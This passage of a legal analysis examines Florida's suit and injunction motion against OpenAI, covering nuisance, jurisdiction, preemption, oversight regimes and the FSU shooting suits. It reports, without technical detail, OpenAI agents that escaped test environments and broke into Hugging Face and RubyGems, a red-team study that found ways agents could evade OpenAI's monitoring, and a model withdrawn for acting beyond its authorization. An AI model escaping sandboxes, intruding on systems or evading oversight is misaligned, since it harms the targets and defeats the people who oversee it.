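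Florida's case differs from *Penelas* in two ways. The plaintiff in *Penelas* was a county, and Florida's legislature had taken gun regulation away from counties, whereas the attorney general acts for the whole state. The trial judge in *Penelas* also reasoned that the manufacturers did not control what criminals did with their guns. OpenAI controls the computers on which it trains and tests its agents, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were not following a criminal customer's instructions. The agent incidents are therefore a stronger basis for a nuisance claim than the FSU shooting, in which a user allegedly misused the product.

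The state still has to show that a nuisance exists or is close to happening. It writes that only "the grace of the Almighty" has kept an OpenAI agent from damaging a water supply or power grid so far, which concedes that no such damage has occurred. Courts can prevent a nuisance before it starts, but they usually want strong evidence that it will happen. The Hugging Face breach shows that OpenAI's agents can break into a technology company. An expert would have to explain how easily they could break into a Florida utility.

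### Did the agents harm Floridians?

The four agent incidents in the motion mainly affected targets outside Florida. In *Millennium Communications v. Attorney General* (2000), the Third District let Florida use FDUTPA to protect consumers in other states because the business was operating from Florida. The statute also covers companies outside Florida that injure people in the state. An OpenAI agent that starts on one computer outside Florida and breaks into another outside Florida fits neither situation.

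The state may find some local effects. The pause in RubyGems registrations presumably inconvenienced a few Florida programmers. Floridians use Hugging Face, and some of the 53 leaked ChatGPT images could belong to people in the state. But Florida would have to identify these people or obtain OpenAI's records, and a short delay in opening an account would hardly justify stopping development of new models.

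The state could use the incidents more effectively as evidence of risk than as separate violations, much as a plaintiff in a car case may show that the same brakes failed in other states. OpenAI's agents operate over the internet, so they can reach a Florida hospital as easily as a company in New York. The incidents also show that OpenAI sometimes failed to notice what its agents were doing. A judge could accept all this and still find that the evidence supports better monitoring more clearly than a ban on new models.

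### Power over work done in California

A judge who has power over OpenAI can, if necessary, order the company to act outside the court's own territory. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the US Supreme Court let a federal court in Texas bar an American from misusing a trademark in Mexico. In a case that film companies brought against a VPN provider, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Granting Expedited Motion for Worldwide Asset Restraint* covered property anywhere in the world. Those were federal courts, but state courts have also long given the parties before them orders about property and conduct elsewhere.

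The Highlands court first needs jurisdiction over OpenAI for the claims in this case. The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies on the revenue OpenAI earns from Floridians. That should be enough for claims about ChatGPT, because the US Supreme Court held in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana* (2021) that a company can be sued where it serves a market and its product injures a resident. The revenue is weaker support for claims about research, because a company's local sales do not give a state's courts jurisdiction over unrelated disputes, and the attack on RubyGems did not result from selling subscriptions in Florida.

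Another difficulty is that under FDUTPA an injunction takes effect "throughout the state". Florida can argue that this phrase ensures a county court's order applies in every county, without reducing the court's ordinary power over a defendant's conduct outside Florida. OpenAI can argue that it limits the order to conduct within the state. Florida's reading seems slightly better because it solves an obvious problem with county courts, but legislators writing a consumer law in the 1970s were probably not thinking about research in other states.

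The US Constitution also limits how far one state can regulate business in another. The leading modern case, *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all of California's pork came from other states, so farmers in those states had to change how they raised pigs to keep selling to Californians. The producers argued that California was regulating farms outside its borders. The US Supreme Court upheld the law, ruling that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large practical effects in other states.

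*Ross* would help Florida if the state asked for a condition on sales. A rule barring OpenAI from offering Floridians a model without an outside review would resemble California's pork law, and OpenAI could avoid it by staying out of the Florida market. The reported request would instead forbid the development itself, as if California had ordered Iowa's farmers to stop raising pigs in small enclosures even if they sold no pork in California. The Court in *Ross* distinguished California's law from one that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state.

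An older case, *BMW v. Gore* (1996), adds to the problem. An Alabama jury had punished the car maker for failing to tell buyers that it had repainted damaged cars. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could not use penalties to change BMW's lawful conduct in other states, and that this limit applied to court judgments as well as statutes. California allows companies to train advanced models without an outsider's approval, so OpenAI would argue that Florida wanted to forbid conduct in San Francisco that is legal there.

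Florida could reply that break-ins are also illegal in California, and that a state may act against a danger that starts outside its borders. This argument would support an order against sending agents onto the internet without effective controls. It would be less convincing as support for an order covering all model development, most of which does not involve break-ins. Florida also has only about 7% of the US population, so most people who would have to wait for a new model had no part in choosing the official who asked for the delay.

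Florida would have some ways to enforce an order even though OpenAI is based in California. Fines for contempt could reach the company's income from Florida customers, and large companies tend to obey court orders while they appeal. But if OpenAI refused, Florida could not count on California's courts to help. The Constitution requires states to respect each other's final judgments, and a temporary injunction is not final. Even for final judgments, the Supreme Court said in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998) that one state need not adopt another's methods of enforcement.

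The judge would also need to know whether OpenAI was obeying. Anyone can see a new chatbot, but to learn about a training run in a data centre, the court would have to rely on OpenAI's own reports, an inspector with access to its systems or employees willing to come forward. This is another practical reason to prefer a rule about releasing models in Florida, because the state could check compliance by opening the app.

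### Federal preemption in late 2026

OpenAI prefers one set of national rules, but in late 2026 no federal statute clearly overrode Florida's request. Walker and Lotz described the case as a test of how far states can go while the federal government declines to set its own guardrails.

The Trump administration has tried to discourage state rules on AI. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

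An executive order does not override state law by itself. Federal preemption needs an act of Congress, a treaty or a regulation authorised by Congress. Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove such a measure from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with recommendations for a national AI law. No such law had been reported by early December.

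Those recommendations would affect Florida's requests very differently. The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considered an interstate matter with national security consequences. It also wanted states to keep their general consumer-protection laws and their power to protect children. If Congress adopted this approach, an order about minors or false advertising would have a good chance of surviving. An order about new models would be much less likely to survive because it would in effect regulate development, even though Florida relies on a general consumer law.

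Until Congress acts, preemption is a weak defence to this request. OpenAI would have to find an existing federal law that conflicts with the order, and a president's preference for light regulation is not a law. The company has also endorsed several state AI bills, so it would be awkward for it to argue that states have no role. The Justice Department could give the Highlands judge its views, but the judge would not have to accept them.

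Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, points out that consumer-protection cases can cover past conduct, which gives them an advantage over new AI laws. This helps with penalties over ChatGPT but not much with future models, for which a statute could define its terms, apply to every developer and assign oversight to a specialised agency.

### Oversight that already exists

Florida's request would be easier to assess if some body already had the job of approving new models. Several arrangements do part of it.

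| Arrangement | Who examines the risk | Independent of OpenAI? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly OpenAI, which publishes its methods and reports to the state | No outside review required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly OpenAI, which reports to a state office | The office is, but it does not approve models | No |
| European Commission | The Commission and experts it appoints | Yes | It can restrict a model's sale in the EU |
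| METR's reviews | METR and other outside researchers | Yes, but OpenAI controls their access | No |
| OpenAI's November 2026 commitments | OpenAI's staff | No | Yes, including during training |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Directors of OpenAI's parent organisation | Partly | It can halt a release |

SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to release a safety report with each new or substantially changed advanced model. They must normally report serious safety incidents to California within 15 days. They must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Waagmeester puts ChatGPT's revenue at $2 billion a month, which is about $1 million every 22 minutes.

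New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to Florida's request because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the ban did not apply to training. Governor Kathy Hochul and the lawmakers later agreed on a version without that ban. Illinois's legislature passed a bill in May 2026 that would require annual outside audits of the largest developers, which is different from requiring approval before each new model.

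The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If ChatGPT's revenue stayed at $2 billion a month, 3% of its annual revenue would be $720 million. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments.

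Even the Commission does not approve each model in advance. The EU's AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption would cover the tests from which the agents escaped. Florida is therefore asking a county-level court for control over a stage of AI development that the EU largely left unregulated, despite having a detailed statute and a specialised office.

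METR knows more about OpenAI's internal systems than most regulators do, but it has no legal power over the company. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is good evidence for Florida's general point that outsiders can find serious gaps. It also shows that a review can lead to changes without a court order if the company agrees to let the reviewers in.

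OpenAI's own staff can act fastest. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It now requires safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. These measures respond directly to the failures described in Florida's motion. But OpenAI writes the rules, judges whether it has met them and can change them.

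The foundation's Safety and Security Committee is a partial exception. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures and halt a release. Its chair does not sit on the board of the for-profit company, but the foundation owns a large stake in that company, so the committee is not independent in the sense that Florida seems to mean. The agreements show that a state attorney general can obtain promises about how OpenAI governs new models, although California and Delaware had unusual bargaining power because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure.

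A Florida judge could combine independent review, like METR's, with OpenAI's ability to stop its own work. The order could require OpenAI to give a named reviewer access to its monitoring records, and to halt a training run if the reviewer found that nobody was monitoring it or that the model could reach the live internet. OpenAI would know what it had to do, and the reviewer could check both conditions without predicting whether a future model would be safe. Because the order would still govern work in California, Florida would first have to establish that the court's authority extends there.

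## OpenAI's response and the case since October

OpenAI responded to the motion in a press statement the day Florida filed it. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said people want to know that companies are developing AI safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", Walker and Lotz reported. He said OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

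The statement does not dispute any of the agent incidents, and it leaves out minors, advertising and ChatGPT's human-like manner. It is mostly about who should restrain OpenAI, first the company itself and then lawmakers writing rules for everyone. Within a day, news emerged that OpenAI had restrained itself by scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It did things nobody had asked or permitted it to do, which was also the problem in the agent incidents. OpenAI can present the decision as proof that its own checks work, though a check before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

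OpenAI also ended its September pause on 1 October, three days after the motion, as it later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This weakened any argument by Florida that an injunction would merely keep things as they were. Since then, an injunction would have had to interrupt work in progress, which judges are generally more reluctant to order before trial.

### The case in Highlands County

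Public reports up to early December 2026 showed no opposition brief, hearing, ruling, appeal or amended complaint in the Highlands case. On 18 November, Digital Policy Alert's timeline ended with the September motion. It listed both the motion and the June complaint as "under deliberation", so the label does not mean that a judge was about to decide.

OpenAI may well have filed a written opposition that nobody reported, because journalists and policy trackers often miss routine court papers. A ruling is much less likely to have gone unreported, since an order to keep minors off ChatGPT or stop work on new models would be national news. No report of a further state filing in November turned up either. Rohrer's article about a "new filing" is dated 29 September and describes the original motion.

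A wait of this length is not unusual. Florida's rules set no general deadline for answering a motion like this one, and judges often do not consider such a motion until a party arranges a hearing. The hearing could take several days if both sides bring experts on child psychology and AI security. The judge may also have to deal with other disputes first, such as any objection by Altman to the court's power over him, which he must raise in his first response to the complaint or lose.

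By 5 December, 68 days had passed since the motion, almost as long as the case had spent in federal court. If Florida has not pressed for a hearing, OpenAI can cite this as further evidence that the request is not urgent. If OpenAI asked for more time, the delay should not count against the state. The court's scheduling records would show which side, if either, was responsible.

The parties could also settle. When Florida sued in June, OpenAI was expected to file for an initial public offering within weeks, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. A company going public must tell investors about serious legal risks, and a possible court order against developing its next product would be a large one. OpenAI might therefore accept stricter rules on children's data and advertising if Florida dropped the request about new models. It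 would find limits on new models much harder to accept, even if Florida dropped the other rules.

Florida also held an election for attorney general on 3 November, five weeks after the motion, and Uthmeier was running for a full term. OpenAI could call the timing political, but a judge would normally decide the motion on the evidence, not Uthmeier's motives. The election does not end the case, because the attorney general's office is the plaintiff. Whoever holds the office when the new term begins in January 2027 can pursue the motion, narrow it or settle the case.

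### The private lawsuits over the FSU shooting

OpenAI has explained its defences more fully in private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. By 22 October it had asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs are private citizens, so these cases avoid the problem that sent Florida's own lawsuit back to Highlands County.

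In one of the suits, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, Law360 reported. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, and American courts rarely require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes.

Florida's courts have been cautious about imposing a duty to warn, even when the defendant was a doctor. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), the Third District Court of Appeal held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn a man whom one of his outpatients later shot dead. The court reasoned that psychiatrists could not predict violence reliably enough and that this one had no control over a voluntary patient. OpenAI could add that it has far more users than a psychiatrist has patients and knows much less about each one.

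The best reply is that the psychiatrist only failed to warn, whereas the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT told the gunman how to operate his weapon. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that people whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk must take reasonable care to reduce it. On that view, OpenAI's duty would come from releasing the chatbot, and the company could have met it by making ChatGPT refuse to answer.

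OpenAI's claim that it could not have known also needs explanation. Its employees may never have seen the conversations, but its software processed every word. After Uthmeier announced his investigation in April, the company said it was continually improving its safeguards "to detect harmful intent", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A plaintiff can ask why those safeguards did not react to the gunman's alleged questions about mass shootings. OpenAI can answer that novelists, students and worried parents ask similar questions, and that reporting all of them to the police would produce a huge number of false alarms.

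OpenAI told the federal court that chatbots are not liable when criminals misuse factual information. It had made a similar point publicly in April, saying that ChatGPT gave information that was widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

This defence is strong for any single answer. A librarian who tells a visitor when the student union is busiest has done nothing wrong, but the same answer looks very different if the visitor has just asked how many victims it takes to get national coverage. A chatbot can use the earlier parts of a conversation when it writes its next reply, so the order and timing of the gunman's questions matter. OpenAI's position is much better if he asked them months apart in separate chats than if he asked them all in one sitting, and the complete logs should show when he asked each one.

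OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT cannot be defective because it is not a product. If OpenAI is right, the plaintiffs cannot use strict liability and would have to prove carelessness.

Courts have long separated objects from the ideas in them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability law covered the book's paper and binding but not its information. The court treated aviation charts differently because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. ChatGPT's explanation of a handgun resembles a page in a book, but a missing age check or a failed safety filter is closer to a faulty part.

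The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* made roughly that distinction when she let product claims proceed over an app's design but not over the ideas its chatbots expressed. The plaintiffs in the shooting cases will therefore do better if they focus on safeguards that OpenAI could have built and did not. But much of the alleged harm lies in ChatGPT's answers, and it may be hard to criticise the safeguards without also criticising the answers they allowed.

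A woman whose husband died in the attack told the court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The distinction between conduct and speech matters because the First Amendment protects how a company designs and tests software much less than it protects what the software writes.

Words can lead to liability if they help someone commit a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That ruling helps the widow less than it first appears to, because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has conceded no such intent, and nobody at the company is known to have wanted the shooting to happen.

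The court had not ruled on these arguments when Law360 reported them. A decision would interest the Highlands judge but would not bind that court, because federal judges can only predict how Florida's courts would answer a question of Florida law. If the private plaintiffs won a verdict against OpenAI, the state would still have to prove the same facts again, because Florida generally lets only the parties to the first case rely on its findings. The state might still benefit from documents and testimony that the private plaintiffs obtain, if the federal court allows them to share the material.

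### Which defences would work against the state

The private plaintiffs want compensation for a past attack, while Florida's motion asks a judge to control OpenAI's future conduct and relies mainly on FDUTPA. Some of OpenAI's defences therefore matter much less in Highlands County, and one matters more.

| Defence | Counts in the complaint that it threatens | Likely effect on the motion |
|---|---|---|
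| No duty to warn | Negligence, gross negligence, failure to warn | Small |
| Not a product | Both strict liability counts | Almost none |
| Facts misused by a criminal | Negligence, strict liability, nuisance | Moderate where the state relies on the shooting to show injury |
| First Amendment | Any count that attacks what ChatGPT writes | Large for minors and human-like manner, small for false advertising |

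A seller can deceive its customers even if it owes no special duty to strangers they might hurt. The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) also covers both goods and services, so showing that ChatGPT is a service would not help OpenAI under that law. If both defences succeeded completely, Florida could lose four of its ten counts and still have the whole legal basis for its injunction.

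The argument about third-party crime matters more to the state's unfairness claim, which requires a substantial injury. If a judge decided that the gunman alone was responsible for the deaths, Florida would have to rely on other injuries to support its requests, such as the suicides, which involve no third-party criminal, and the collection of children's data. It could still use the shooting in its deception claim.

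The First Amendment is a greater obstacle to Florida's motion than to the private suits, because an injunction can stop lawful speech before anyone hears it, while damages punish speech afterward. A jury could award damages for a few dangerous answers without changing how ChatGPT answers other questions. Florida's requests about minors and first-person language would affect millions of harmless conversations.

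OpenAI may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of material someone else provided. The law overrides conflicting state law, so it would apply to suits by a state attorney general as well as by private plaintiffs. But ChatGPT composes its own replies, and at a US Supreme Court hearing in 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect material generated by AI. The law would help OpenAI even less against a claim about its own advertisements.

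### How others have reacted

Privacy advocates at EPIC praised the lawsuit the day Florida filed it, highlighting the alleged collection of children's data and dangerous medical advice. Their statement came almost four months before the motion, so it is not an endorsement of a ban on minors or new models. The age checks needed to keep minors out could also conflict with EPIC's concern for privacy.

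Free-speech groups have reasons to oppose much of what Florida wants. In June 2025, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) asked to take part in *Garcia* to support an early appeal on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) also describes its work against civil lawsuits that threaten free speech, which it distinguishes from government regulation. Florida's case combines the two, because the state is seeking rules for a chatbot through a civil lawsuit. The American Civil Liberties Union helped represent the websites that challenged Texas's age checks in *Paxton*. It lost that case, but its concern about adults having to identify themselves before they can read applies more strongly to a general-purpose chatbot than to a pornography site.

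Legal scholars disagree about both the private suits and whether AI output is speech. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, pointed out in 2023 that courts have rarely held people liable for careless words, even when someone acted on them and got hurt, because courts worried that fear of lawsuits would stop people from sharing useful information. This supports OpenAI's argument about duty, but a company can test a chatbot millions of times before releasing it, which isn't possible with a friend who gives careless advice.

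The closest comparison is Uthmeier's lawsuit against TikTok in a St. Lucie County state court under HB 3, Florida's social media law. News From The States (2026) reported that TikTok wants the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the law is vague and violates the First Amendment. The company wrote in a filing that HB 3 "silences the very minors the law purports to protect".

OpenAI could borrow both arguments. The one about silencing minors fits ChatGPT less well, because teenagers use TikTok to address an audience and mostly use ChatGPT to get answers. The vagueness argument fits better, because HB 3 at least contains definitions that legislators debated, whereas the motion asks a judge to decide what counts as a human attribute. A ruling from St. Lucie County would not bind the Highlands judge, but it would show how another Florida trial court views the attorney general's power to keep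 minors off a popular service.

Not all child-safety advocates have wanted to exclude teenagers. Common Sense Media, which opposes AI companions for under-18s, agreed with OpenAI in January 2026 to back a joint California ballot proposal on children and chatbots that included age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. The group evidently decided it could get stricter safeguards by working with the company. Florida's supporters could answer that a company facing a possible ban has more reason to offer good terms.

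Other attorneys general share many of Florida's concerns but have generally asked for less. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked the companies to accept independent audits and to let outside reviewers test models before release and publish their findings without company approval. Florida has also requested independent oversight, but the attorneys general addressed many companies and did not ask any of them to stop training models. In January 2026, Kentucky became another state to use its consumer-protection law against a chatbot company when it sued Character.AI. Both the letter and the Kentucky case concerned chatbots that were already in use or soon would be, rather than a company's internal research.
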